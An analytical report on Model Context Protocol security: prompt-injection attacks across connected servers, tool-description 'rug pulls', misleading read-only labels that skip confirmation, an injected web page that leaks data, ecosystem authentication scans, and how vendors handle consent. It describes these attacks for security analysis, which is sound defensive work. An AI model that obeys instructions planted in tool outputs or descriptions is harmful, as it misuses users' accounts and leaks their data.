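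Better tokens can't fill the gap. Dhamsania reports that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, connected five MCP servers to one agent and measured an attack success rate of 78.3%. That rate surely depends on the model and its defences, but the mechanism is general. A compromised server puts instructions in its output, and the agent follows them and misuses other servers that haven't been compromised. Each of those calls can carry a valid token, because the agent has permission to make it.

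For that reason, companies have started to look for their own ways to enforce security rules. Microsoft's guidance, as Dhamsania describes it, recommends a gateway in front of all of a company's servers that rejects calls without a valid token and raises an alarm if a tool's definition changes. The gateway can apply one policy to all of those servers, but it doesn't protect someone at home whose AI application connects to servers directly.

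### The dispute with OX Security

In April 2026 a security company accused Anthropic of leaving a dangerous default in the software kits that developers use to build on MCP. To start a local server, the kits run whatever command appears in the application's settings. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a design flaw, because any product that lets outsiders influence those settings may let them run their own commands. It says the flaw affects the official kits in every supported language and that developers inherit the risk without knowing it.

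OX Security counted more than 150 million downloads and estimated that up to 200,000 servers were vulnerable. Its researchers ran commands on six live platforms, which they told ITPro belonged to companies with paying customers (*AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*). They made more than 30 private reports to affected projects, which led to at least ten public listings of serious vulnerabilities. The demonstrations on live systems are stronger evidence than the totals, since one developer can account for many downloads and 200,000 is an upper estimate. OX Security sells tools that detect the problem.

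Anthropic declined to change the design and called the behaviour "expected". According to OX Security, Anthropic considers the way the kits start local servers a secure default and holds developers responsible for checking what goes into the settings. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that "expected" is the only word Anthropic itself put on the record. The protocol's security guidance similarly describes this way of connecting as "not inherently vulnerable" and concentrates on restricting and isolating the programs it starts.

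Anthropic has a reasonable technical case. Starting a local server means running a program, so a kit that couldn't run programs couldn't start one. If a product lets strangers edit its settings, that is its developers' mistake. OX Security proposed that the kits accept only commands from an approved list. This would have reduced the danger but not eliminated it, since OX Security's own table of vulnerabilities includes a product whose approved list an attacker could bypass.

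OX Security has the stronger argument about who is best placed to act. One change to the official kits would have reached every project that updated them, whereas the researchers had to contact projects one by one. In the same month, Anthropic was promoting open protocols as a way to design security in once, yet it left this work to each deployment. The July list of specification changes includes no new limit on which commands a kit may run.

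### Who decides on changes

Anthropic no longer owned MCP by the time of the dispute. The November 2025 revision had set up a formal governance structure with working groups for particular subjects, and in December Anthropic donated the protocol to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation. OX Security still took its complaint to Anthropic, which answered it.

The foundation oversees the project, while maintainers run the specification from day to day. The governance team has lead maintainers and core maintainers, and the Model Context Protocol blog has announced an addition to each group as the project has grown. Companies other than Anthropic also contribute. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, supplied an extension for long-running tasks, and a Google Cloud engineer said in the July release post that the company was proud to continue shaping the standard.

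This makes the later rules weaker evidence for premise 3. Parecki thanked nine people for contributing to the June 2025 authorization changes, and described long discussions about making MCP fit existing OAuth systems. Anthropic deserves some credit for choosing an open process in which specialists could repair the first version. But a method for checking who may see an account's data is one of the most basic protections, and it was added after release with considerable outside help. That is evidence against the claim that a safety-focused lab, left to itself, writes safer conventions at the start.

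The current process may also make it easier to adopt rules about messages than rules about people. Since July 2026, a proposal to change the standard can't become final until the project has a matching conformance test, which is an automated check that software behaves as the specification requires. The project uses the same tests to grade its official software kits. A test can easily check whether software rejects a token meant for another server. Making approval of dangerous tool calls a MUST would require a test for a prompt that appears in each company's own application, outside the kits.

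## Whether the people who run MCP servers follow the rules

Those conformance tests grade the official kits, but nobody has to pass one before putting a server online. Since 2025, several research teams have counted MCP servers, read their code or connected to them over the internet. The teams' headline figures for missing authentication range from under 10% to over 90%, mainly because the teams counted different things.

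*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) collected 17,630 entries over 14 days from six online marketplaces that list MCP software. Removing placeholders, inactive copies and projects without working code left 8,401 projects, of which 8,060 were servers. About 11% of the servers contained code that might call sensitive functions, often related to authentication. A revised security rule takes effect on a server only if someone updates it, and developers had updated 40.9% of the servers in the previous 90 days. The study also reports that 21.9% had been inactive for over a year, which is hard to believe because MCP was barely a year old at the end of 2025.

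### Servers without a login

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (May 2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues sent an MCP greeting to 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected machines, and 7,973 replied as live servers. Of these, 40.55% required no credentials to use their tools, 30.45% used OAuth, and 29% relied on a fixed key or token. Most of the open servers they examined more closely were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one, intended for internal use, gave any visitor access to more than 5,000 customer records, including phone numbers and home or business addresses.

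*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reported a much higher figure. In July 2026, Padilla drew on eleven sources, confirmed 640 live servers and ran security tests on 414, of which 380 (91.8%) had no OAuth. A server that requires a fixed key also counts as having no OAuth, so the 380 weren't necessarily all open to anyone. Padilla also excluded servers that answered the first contact with an authentication error, so the sample left out many protected servers. In a separate count from the 21 July scan, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone call their tools without credentials.

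*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) is a census of the official MCP registry, a public catalogue where developers list their servers, as of August 2026. Kraishan found 21,643 servers, obtained source code for 14,353 and used a scanner to search the code for suspicious patterns, without contacting any servers. In 9.57% of the 14,353, the scanner found signs that the server might be exposed to the network without authentication, such as code that switches authentication off or accepts requests from any website. Kraishan checked 42 of these findings by hand and judged 30 correct, which lowers the estimate to 6.83%.

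The registry includes many programs that run on the user's own computer and never accept a network connection. These programs lower Kraishan's percentage, while Padilla and Zhou's team could find only servers on the internet. Source code also doesn't show how an operator set up a server. A company may put a login gateway in front of code that has no login, or turn off a protection that the code provides.

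The hosting company also affects the results. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, reached 76 servers. Of the 56 on Smithery, a commercial hosting platform, 53 required a login, compared with 10 of the 20 hosted elsewhere. Smithery puts a single OAuth gateway in front of every server it hosts, so developers there don't have to build their own. The sample is small, and careful developers may be more likely to choose Smithery. Still, the share of servers found to require a login could vary greatly depending on whether a scan includes one large platform.

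| Study | What the researcher examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | Tools open to anyone without credentials | 40.55% |
| Padilla | 414 servers that accepted testing | No OAuth, even if the server required a key | 91.8% |
| Padilla | 464 servers confirmed on 21 July | Tools open to anyone without credentials | 23% |
| Sohail | 20 reachable servers outside Smithery | A list of tools visible without a login | 35% |
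| Kraishan | Source code for 14,353 registry entries | Code suggesting exposure without authentication | 9.57%, or 6.83% after correction |

### Logins with flaws

Servers that use OAuth can still use it badly. Zhou and colleagues found at least one flaw in each of the 119 OAuth servers they could fully test. On 114 of them, anyone could register an application and choose any web address to receive its login codes. An attacker could register their own address, send a user a link, and receive the code if the user approved the request. On 81 servers, the researchers could remove or weaken PKCE, a check that makes a stolen code useless to anyone except the application that requested it. On 72, the consent page did not show where the code would go, so a user had little chance of noticing the attack.

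These rates cover only servers that let applications register automatically, a method MCP's maintainers have since deprecated. The most common flaw occurs in that method. The flaws are real, however, and the researchers' reports led to nine public vulnerability listings.

Servers may also fail to control access after login. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, analysed 6,137 servers and judged 46.4% insecure, either because they never checked authorization or because they saved one approval and reused it for later callers. For example, a server might log in to a company's Slack account when it starts, then post messages for any program that can reach it. The total probably overstates the practical danger because it includes servers meant to run on one person's computer, where there may be only one caller. In a separate analysis of 87 popular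 projects, the team found eight with authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands remotely.

### Labels and confirmation

Developers are much more reliable about the parts of the protocol that software needs in order to work. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, a 2026 paper, found that all 1,856 tools it examined had the required name, description and input format, but only 325 had the optional labels called annotations.

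Even when labels are present, they may mean little. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) covers 98,291 tools on remote servers in the official registry. More than half were labeled read-only but also had a setting for whether they were destructive, which is irrelevant for a read-only tool. A single publisher accounted for much of this, but the share was still 26% without that publisher's tools.

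A server can also ask the user for confirmation itself, through elicitation. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang et al., 2026) searched 1,000 code repositories from the registry for tools that could irreversibly delete data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. It estimated that 90% of these tools (uncertainty range 82% to 95%) had no confirmation step on the server.

Even the few servers that did ask for confirmation could often act without the user's answer. The researchers found 168 tools that by default used elicitation before a destructive action. If the host could not show the question to the user, 38 did not run, but the other 130 could. Thirty of those went ahead without confirmation, and 100 accepted a confirmation that the AI model could supply itself. The developer of a server for QGIS, a mapping program, left confirmation off by default "because MCP clients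 gate destructive tool calls themselves". That was a reasonable reading of the specification, which makes hosts responsible for consent, but Yao and colleagues found no default approval step in 32 of the 41 open-source hosts and development kits they checked.

### Changes after approval

Consent also depends on the tool staying the same after the user has approved it. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 registry servers that had published more than one version. Developers had changed the description, software packages or network address of 51.1% of them, and 40.6% had at least one silent change, in which the description or destination changed but the server's identifiers stayed the same. And 370 servers, or 4.2%, had moved to a different host under the same name.

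Suppose a user has set the calendar server's event tool to "always allow". If the developer rewrites the tool's description, the model receives instructions the user has never seen, as in the WhatsApp demonstration by Invariant Labs. If the developer changes the code but keeps the description, neither the user nor the model can see the change. If the server moves, the user's schedule and Maria's email address may go to someone else's machine. In each case, the application can still find an approval under the same name and make the call without asking the user.

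The user's approval covers only what the tool did on the day they gave it, not whatever replaces it. Asking before every call would help only partly, because the user would see the event's title and time but not what the new code does with them. Security researchers call a malicious change of this kind a "rug pull". According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, current clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes.

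The 40.6% figure doesn't measure how often this happens, because most of the silent changes were edits to a server's description in the registry, and many may have corrected typing errors. Kraishan thinks most of the moves to new hosts were routine. But the registry does not record tool definitions, which are what a user approves, so the census could not detect changes to them. Kraishan proposes that the registry start recording them and treat a change of host as a reason to ask for consent again. In the meantime, applications could store a server's host and a fingerprint of its software, and warn the user when either changes.

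### Anthropic's remedy

Anthropic acknowledged in its March 2026 submission to NIST that "Security norms for an open tool ecosystem are underdeveloped". The measurements fit Anthropic's complaint that the market rewards speed. Zhou and colleagues think many developers built only what they needed to make a connection work and left the security checks incomplete. Padilla puts more of the blame on defaults, arguing that the easiest way to set up a network server leaves it without authentication.

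Anthropic also told NIST that the operator of a remote tool can change how the tool behaves after it has been approved, and that the agent cannot detect the change. Anthropic's main remedy is "curation by trusted parties". It keeps a directory of connectors it has reviewed, lets users add others, and advises them to try those others in an isolated environment before giving them real data. It asked NIST to spread good practice by describing secure defaults for tool developers, reasonable vetting for marketplaces, and what users should be able to expect before they connect an agent to a tool.

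Smithery's gateway suggests that an intermediary can succeed where individual developers don't, at least with logins. Reviewing servers also seems better than relying on popularity, since Kraishan found almost no relationship between a project's popularity on GitHub and the number of security findings in its code. But a review only covers a server as it was when it was reviewed. Among the registry servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day, so a directory would have to keep checking. In its answer on curation, Anthropic gave no figures on how much safer its reviewed connectors are.

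Curation also moves enforcement from the protocol to whoever runs the directory. A rival that adopts MCP gets the message format but not Anthropic's reviews, unless it also uses Anthropic's directory. If the safety of open tools depends on curation, adopting the protocol alone does not spread that protection.

### Broken rules and missing rules

Some server operators clearly broke the absolute requirements to validate inputs and control access. Padilla found a document-search server that put the user's text straight into a database query, so a crafted search could return records it should not have. Its maintainer has since fixed it. The owner of the exposed customer records failed to control access. Padilla also found 687 tools advertising the ability to run system commands with no authentication, and many of the people behind them appear to have failed to control access too.

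The rule that a proxy must show users the address receiving access also seems to have had little effect. Of the 119 OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 passed users on to another service and 72 did not show that address, so at least 34 did both. The rule probably applies to most of those.

The rules also require servers to clean up their outputs. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) reports that five test injections passed through an MCP software development kit unchanged. It is less clear what a server's developer could do about this, since nobody can reliably separate hidden instructions from ordinary text.

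Compliance looks better on token passthrough, which the specification bans outright. Kraishan estimated that about 0.5% of the scanned servers did it, though many of the others may never handle a user's token.

Most of the large percentages, however, describe practices the rules allowed. The specification makes authorization optional, although Sohail describes OAuth as mandatory for hosted servers, so the 40.55% of live servers without authentication should not be counted as breaking the rules. Operators were also free to leave tools unlabelled and to skip confirmation. The specification does not state whether a server should refuse or proceed when the host cannot ask the user, and Huang and colleagues note that it does not mandate how to tie a saved authorization to a particular caller. Even some of the most common OAuth flaws fall partly into this group, because the rules on PKCE enforcement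 and receiving addresses are recommendations (SHOULD), which Zhou and colleagues ask the maintainers to make requirements (MUST).

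## Which consent rules OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted with the protocol

A server's developer can reasonably leave confirmation to the host if the host asks the user. Yao and colleagues found that most of the open-source hosts and kits they checked had no default approval step, but many people use agents through products from a few large companies. Premise 4 depends on what those companies did when they adopted MCP. OpenAI and Microsoft ask users for approval before many of the changes an agent makes, with some large exceptions, and OpenAI did so before MCP existed.

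### Adoption in spring 2025

In March 2025, four months after MCP's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would support MCP across its products. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's kit for building agents supported it by then. In May OpenAI added support to its Responses API, which lets developers use its models in their own software, and later that year to ChatGPT's developer mode. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, announced MCP support for Google's Gemini models in April. On 12 May Microsoft (2025) presented MCP support in its code editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code), and a week later it announced an early preview of it for Windows 11.

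Altman explained OpenAI's adoption of the protocol by saying that "people love MCP". That fits the simpler of the two mechanisms behind premise 4, in which rivals adopt the tooling because it connects their products to more services. It doesn't suggest that OpenAI felt pressure to match Anthropic on safety.

The protocol has kept growing since. By July 2026, monthly downloads of the software kits had passed 400 million, and Anthropic listed more than 950 servers in its own directory. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, because automated systems often download the same kit again each time they test a program. Downloads also don't show how hosts handle consent, because each host's maker has to build that part separately.

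### ChatGPT

ChatGPT users can connect an MCP server of their choice in two ways. The older one is developer mode, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* calls "powerful but dangerous". By default, users must confirm every write action, meaning a call that changes something. They can tell ChatGPT to remember their answer for a particular tool, but only for that conversation.

The newer way doesn't require developer mode. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, a user whose account allows it can add a server from the Plugins page after ticking a box to accept the risk. ChatGPT's general app permissions then determine when it asks for approval. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, and allow everything. The third applies unless the user or their employer has chosen another. With that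 setting, ChatGPT takes low-risk actions without asking, and it may ask about riskier ones or refuse them.

Under that setting, ChatGPT could check whether Thursday is free without asking. It might well ask before inviting Maria, because OpenAI lists sending an invitation as an example of an action that may need more review. ChatGPT's default is closer to the MCP tools page's confirmation for "sensitive operations" than to the stricter main page of the 2024 specification, and OpenAI decides which operations are sensitive.

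OpenAI's documents also conflict on how firm the rule is. The *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), published in June for business customers, describes write operations on custom MCP servers as "designed to always require explicit user confirmation", but the help page on custom servers says only that ChatGPT "may ask". Either OpenAI has changed the rule or the whitepaper overstated it. The whitepaper gives some support to the second explanation, because it also says administrators can have ChatGPT ask only before important or sensitive actions.

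### OpenAI's API

The default is stricter in the Responses API, where OpenAI's own systems call the MCP server. OpenAI pauses before each call, whether it reads or writes data, and sends the developer's software an approval request with the tool's name and inputs. The software must return an approval that includes the request's ID, and each approval covers one call. This message records that somebody approved a particular action, and the MCP specification has no equivalent.

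The approval has to come from the developer, though, and not necessarily from the user. A company that sells a scheduling assistant could pass each approval request on to its customer, or it could write software that approves everything. It can also turn approvals off by setting them to "never". OpenAI recommends this only for servers that the developer has come to trust, and advises developers to always require approval for sensitive actions.

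OpenAI's sample code is less strict than its default. The quickstart example sets approvals to "never", which is reasonable because it only searches public documentation. But an older example on the same page uses the same setting when reading a user's Google Calendar. Developers often start by copying an example, so many may never encounter the strict default.

### Microsoft and Google

VS Code's default is Manual permissions. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* explains that an action needs the user's confirmation unless a setting or an earlier approval already allows it. The user can switch to Assisted permissions, under which a language model assesses each call and the user sees only those it doesn't approve, or to Allow all, which removes the prompts. VS Code shows a warning the first time the user selects either one, and an employer can block both.

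Worktree sessions are an exception and always use Allow all. A worktree is a separate copy of a project's files that programmers sometimes give an agent so that its changes don't conflict with theirs. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that a worktree separates files but does not limit access to the machine or to outside services. An agent working there with a calendar tool could therefore invite Maria without asking anyone.

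Microsoft mostly leaves it to users to vet servers. If someone clicks a link to install a server, VS Code opens a page where they can review its configuration first. But a project can also contain a file that lists servers for VS Code to start, and once the user marks the project as trusted, those servers can start without another prompt. A programmer who trusts a stranger's project in order to edit the code may also be agreeing to run the stranger's MCP server.

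The evidence on Google is much thinner. In a post on Google's developer forum, *How to auto-approve specific local MCP tools (bypass “Accept” prompt) in Antigravity?*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity complains that it asks for approval every time the agent calls a tool on the user's own server, even though that tool only logs interactions. The user reports that a setting that works in other companies' products had no effect in Antigravity. If the account is accurate, Antigravity was stricter than ChatGPT or VS Code, at least at that time. But one complaint can't establish a policy, and this one doesn't cover Google's command-line tool, its API or the MCP servers it hosts for customers.

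The following table compares these products with Anthropic's.

| Product | Does it ask before a tool acts? | Is asking the default? | Can the user or developer turn it off? | Who vets servers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Sometimes, depending on the risk. Developer mode asks before write actions | Yes, for write actions in developer mode. Elsewhere low-risk actions go ahead | Yes, for some individual apps. In developer mode, for one tool and one conversation | OpenAI reviews the apps it lists. Users and employers vet custom servers |
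| OpenAI's API | Yes, but it asks the developer's software | Yes, for every call | Yes | The developer |
| Google's Antigravity | Yes, by one user's account | Apparently | That user found no way to | The user, for a server they set up themselves |
| Microsoft's VS Code | Yes, unless a setting or earlier approval allows the action | Yes, except in worktree sessions | Yes, unless an employer prevents it | Mostly the user |
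| Microsoft's Windows registry (preview) | It asks before giving access to the user's files | Yes | A setting reduces the protections | Microsoft sets requirements for listing |
| Anthropic's Claude apps and Claude Code | Claude Code asks before changing code or systems. In the apps, users can choose for each action | Yes, in Claude Code | Yes | Anthropic reviews its directory. Users vet other servers |

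Anthropic's products don't appear much stricter. Its apps offer an "always allow" option, and VS Code has a setting that lets Claude's agent bypass every permission check. Microsoft advises people to use that setting only in an isolated environment without internet access. Anthropic tells Claude Code users to verify that they trust each server before connecting it, much as OpenAI and Microsoft do.

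OpenAI and Microsoft have both begun to let software make some of the approval decisions that users used to make. ChatGPT approves low-risk actions, and Assisted permissions in VS Code relies on a model's judgement. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has a similar option that sends approval requests to an automatic reviewer. This may protect people better than prompts they no longer read, although Microsoft warns that its model can make mistakes. But the specification recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, which users can't do if the call is approved without being shown to them.

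### A label that removes the question

OpenAI's use of the read-only label shows how a company can adopt part of a safety rule. In developer mode, ChatGPT follows the MCP annotation readOnlyHint, which a server uses to declare that a tool changes nothing, and treats every tool without that label as a write action. Only write actions need confirmation by default, so a tool with the label can run without a prompt. OpenAI doesn't state this outright, but its documentation strongly implies it.

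Suppose a stranger's calendar server labels a tool called "find free time" as read-only, but the tool deletes events. When the user asks whether Thursday is free, ChatGPT calls the tool without asking for confirmation, and the events disappear. If the server had left off the label, ChatGPT would have asked first, but the user would have seen only a harmless name and a date, so the confirmation request might not have helped much.

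MCP's ban on trusting labels from untrusted servers covers this situation. Whether ChatGPT breaks the rule depends on what makes a server trusted, which the Model Context Protocol tools page does not define. In a March post on annotations, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers acknowledge that most clients treat a server as trusted once it is installed. By that standard ChatGPT complies, because a developer-mode user chose to connect the server. But the rule then restricts almost nothing, because somebody installed nearly every server an agent can call, including the malicious ones.

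MCP's maintainers saw the problem before they adopted the labels. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a label "knowing that it's not trustable". Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore every label from an untrusted server. The maintainers compromised by calling all the labels hints and letting each client decide how much weight to give them. In their March post, they list skipping the confirmation dialog as one thing a client might do with a read-only label, but add that a label from an untrusted server is no use for this. OpenAI therefore used the label as intended, but its documentation doesn't include a separate test of whether the server can be trusted.

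OpenAI did adopt the cautious part of MCP's design, which is to assume by default that an unlabelled tool can change things. More than four-fifths of the tools in the sample described earlier had no labels, so ChatGPT would treat them as write actions. This protection will cover fewer tools as server developers add labels, which MCP's maintainers encourage them to do.

A tool correctly labeled read-only can also be used to leak data. OpenAI's API guide describes a web page with instructions telling a model to look up a customer in a company's records and put the customer's email address into a web link. When the agent opens the link, whoever runs the site receives the address, even though the search tool only read the records. MCP has another label, openWorldHint, for tools that interact with the outside world, but the developer-mode documentation mentions only the read-only label.

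Microsoft has moved away from letting the read-only label affect approval. In VS Code's older system for running agents, which Microsoft plans to remove in February 2027, the label affects whether the user sees a prompt. For the replacement, *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot* tells developers not to assume that the label bypasses approval, because annotations "describe behavior, not permission grants". This guidance is closer to MCP's rule than OpenAI's practice is.

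The two companies started from the same text, so the difference must come from their own choices. Following the label is easy and spares users some prompts, but meeting the condition attached to it is harder because a company would need to find out which servers are trustworthy. OpenAI states in its whitepaper that it does not vet or certify custom MCP apps.

### Where rivals went further

Some of the rivals' protections are stronger than anything in the specification. Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) set out conditions that a server must meet before Windows will list it. Its developer must sign the code, so that Microsoft can trace its origin and withdraw it. The server must declare the privileges it needs and undergo security testing, and it can't change its tool definitions while running. That last condition would block the attack in the WhatsApp demonstration,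 where a server replaced a harmless tool description with hidden instructions.

Microsoft also planned to route all traffic between clients and servers through a Windows proxy. In November, Microsoft (2025) said that for servers in the registry, the proxy checks which client is calling, enforces permissions and logs every interaction, and that each server runs by default in a contained environment with its own identity. An operating system can therefore provide a second check on consent by blocking calls that the host should have stopped.

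Microsoft had promised that users would approve each pairing of a client and a tool, with separate control over individual resources. But according to its documentation from mid-2026, the preview grants file access to a whole host. If a user lets one server read their documents, every other server that host uses can read them too. Servers packaged as MCP bundles, a simpler format, can't run in containment. In May 2026, a year after announcing the registry, Microsoft still described it as a prerelease product that might change substantially.

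OpenAI has gone further mainly for business customers. When an administrator approves a custom server for a workspace, ChatGPT stores a copy of the server's tools and their inputs. If the developer later changes them, the changes don't take effect until an administrator has reviewed them, and ChatGPT displays the differences. *MCP-38* reported that current clients don't alert users when a tool's definition changes. OpenAI's review process at least partly addresses this, but it doesn't cover changes to the code behind a tool that leave its definition the same.

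Administrators can also restrict what an agent puts into a tool call. For example, they could let an email tool send messages only to addresses inside the company. If an attacker then hid an instruction in a calendar entry telling the model to forward the user's last ten emails, ChatGPT would refuse to send them to an outside address, even if the model was fooled and the user approved the request without reading it. Unlike an approval prompt, this protection works when nobody is paying attention, but it requires an administrator, which people who use ChatGPT at home don't have.

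### Copied or reinvented

Software asked users to approve sensitive actions long before MCP. Since 2012, iPhones have asked users before letting an app read their calendar, and Android phones have done so since 2015. In November 2023, a year before MCP's release, OpenAI launched GPT Actions, which let customised versions of ChatGPT call outside services, and ChatGPT asked users to confirm calls that could have consequences. OpenAI extended this practice to MCP when it required confirmation for write actions in developer mode.

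Microsoft has a similar design that doesn't involve MCP. Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office software, asks users by default before it sends data to certain plugins. It normally offers to "always allow" requests that fetch information, but not those that create, change or delete it. It isn't clear whether this design is older than MCP. A company can make this distinction without MCP's labels because web requests already separate reading from writing.

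The companies' stated reasons don't credit Anthropic for their consent rules either. One of Microsoft's principles for MCP on Windows is that the user controls all security-sensitive operations, which closely resembles MCP's first principle of user consent and control. Microsoft's engineers had clearly studied the protocol, because they list its optional authentication among the risks. But Microsoft attributes its approach to the Secure Future Initiative, its company-wide security programme, and never mentions MCP's consent principles. It also says it is working with Anthropic to help the protocol meet growing security needs, so Microsoft is influencing the protocol too. OpenAI justifies its API approvals as a way for developers to keep control over the data they share, and it doesn't cite the specification either.

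A defender of premise 4 could reply that companies rarely credit a competitor, and that the specification may have discouraged rivals from dropping their confirmation prompts as agents became more capable. This is possible but hard to show, because ChatGPT already asked for confirmation before it supported MCP, and VS Code's agent mode and the Windows registry were too new in May 2025 to have a settled earlier practice for comparison.

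OpenAI and Microsoft copied the parts of MCP that two programs have to agree on. ChatGPT's developer mode refers developers to MCP's definition of the read-only label. ChatGPT also follows MCP's login procedure when a server asks for it, and Microsoft tells developers of servers for VS Code to implement the protocol's authorization rules. OpenAI also copied the permissive parts, and lets users connect servers that have no authentication.

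This pattern supports a narrower version of premise 4. Anthropic's protocol spread rules about labels and logins, because a company that ignored them would have trouble connecting to other companies' servers. Ignoring the rule about asking the user would cause no such trouble, and OpenAI and Microsoft each wrote their own version, sometimes stricter than MCP's and sometimes looser.

The rivals have also worked together on rules for MCP. OpenAI and GitHub, which Microsoft owns, drafted a proposal for labels that would mark sensitive data and untrusted content, based on gaps they found while running MCP in their products. If the labels showed that an agent had read untrusted content, a client could require approval before the agent sent out private data. The proposal was still a draft in March 2026, when a group that included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division was forming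 to consider it alongside four other proposals.

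## Setting norms by publishing guidance and by releasing products

MCP combined written rules with free software, and rivals adopted the software more than the rules. Anthropic has also tried the two methods separately. It has published policies that other companies could copy without using anything it makes, and it has released agent products early, partly to encounter their safety problems sooner.

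### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and, according to GovAI, was the first company to publish a policy of this kind. The company promised not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, which Anthropic based on the biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. A level 2 model is about as risky as other kinds of technology. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that a level 3 model could help an unskilled person do weapons-related work that would otherwise take a PhD in virology. Before releasing such a model, Anthropic has to stop it from giving that help and make it harder to steal.

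In the same talk, in March 2025, Amodei said that "the other companies all followed suit" within a few months. The dates only partly support this. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework after three months, but Google DeepMind took eight months to publish a similar policy and Meta took 17. The idea has since spread widely. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve developers whose policies share elements including danger thresholds, protection against theft of the model, limits on misuse, and conditions for halting a release.

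Companies under the same pressures could have produced similar policies without copying Anthropic. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris the following February. Meta published its framework that February, so the deadline explains the timing better than Anthropic's example does. It explains the content less well, because Anthropic had tied safeguards to danger thresholds before governments asked anyone to. Other companies probably took much of their template from Anthropic, under pressure that came largely from governments. Amodei had hoped for something like this, but it would mean that Anthropic's example needed government pressure to spread.

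Amodei also said in that talk that Anthropic's commitments had "held up pretty well" so far. Eleven months later the company rewrote the policy and moved away from hard commitments made in advance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has separate sections for safety recommendations to the whole industry, a roadmap of Anthropic's own safety goals, and regular Risk Reports on its models. No finding in a Risk Report automatically blocks a release.

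Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and it had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't keep to similar ones. The race-to-the-top theory holds that rivals will follow because Anthropic has gone first, so it is awkward that Anthropic made key commitments conditional on what rivals did.

GovAI defended the rewrite, arguing that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company won't keep. It hoped that other companies would adopt roadmaps and Risk Reports too, though it noted that both still rely largely on self-reporting. This is a fair defence of Anthropic's candour, but other companies may still use the rewrite as an excuse. The policy has also kept changing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and its *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists updated thresholds for automated AI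 research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Frequent revision may suit a fast-moving technology, but it gives other companies no fixed rule to copy.

### The 2025 framework and the AI Agent Index

Anthropic's August 2025 framework for trustworthy agents is much looser than the scaling policy. It has five principles: keep humans in control, make the agent's behaviour transparent, align it with what people want, protect privacy, and secure its interactions with other systems. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent that finds a company overspending on software should probably get approval before it cancels any subscriptions. In another, an agent told to "organize my files" might delete apparent duplicates and rearrange every folder, which is far more than the user wanted.

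In the framework, Anthropic acknowledges unsolved problems, such as how much of an agent's plan to show the user. Too little detail leaves people guessing, and too much overwhelms them. But Anthropic sets no thresholds or tests and doesn't ask developers to report anything. Another company could endorse all five principles without changing its product, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it had followed them.

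There is better evidence on what developers disclose. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025, almost five months after Anthropic published the framework. The researchers searched public documents, invited the developers to correct the entries, and recorded 45 items of information about each agent. Eight of the items concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 entries. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* calls disclosure "dangerously lagging".

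| What the researchers found in public information | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Support for MCP | 20 |
| A bug bounty or a way to report vulnerabilities | 18 |
| A reference to a safety framework such as Anthropic's scaling policy | 15 |
| A sandbox or virtual machine to contain the agent | 9 |
| Defences against prompt injection | 7 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| A safety report on the agent itself | 4 |
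| Testing by a third party | 3 |

The four agents with their own safety reports, known as system cards, were Claude Code, Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Codex. Most other developers had at best a report on the underlying model. Tests of the model alone can miss dangers that come from an agent's tools, memory and planning.

Claude Code was the only agent with public information on all eight safety items, so Anthropic disclosed more than its competitors. There is little sign that the framework led those competitors to disclose more. The other three reports came from companies that already published such reports on their models, and OpenAI released the one on ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, before the framework existed. But five months is a short time for guidance to work, and Staufer and colleagues measured disclosure rather than safety, so their results could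 miss developers that protect users well but publish nothing about it.

Of the same 30 agents, 20 support MCP. The comparison isn't quite fair to guidance, because a connector gives a company something to sell, while a safety report is mostly extra work. But that difference in incentives is the main reason to expect products to spread faster than guidance. The safety rules built into a product won't necessarily spread with it.

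### Computer use

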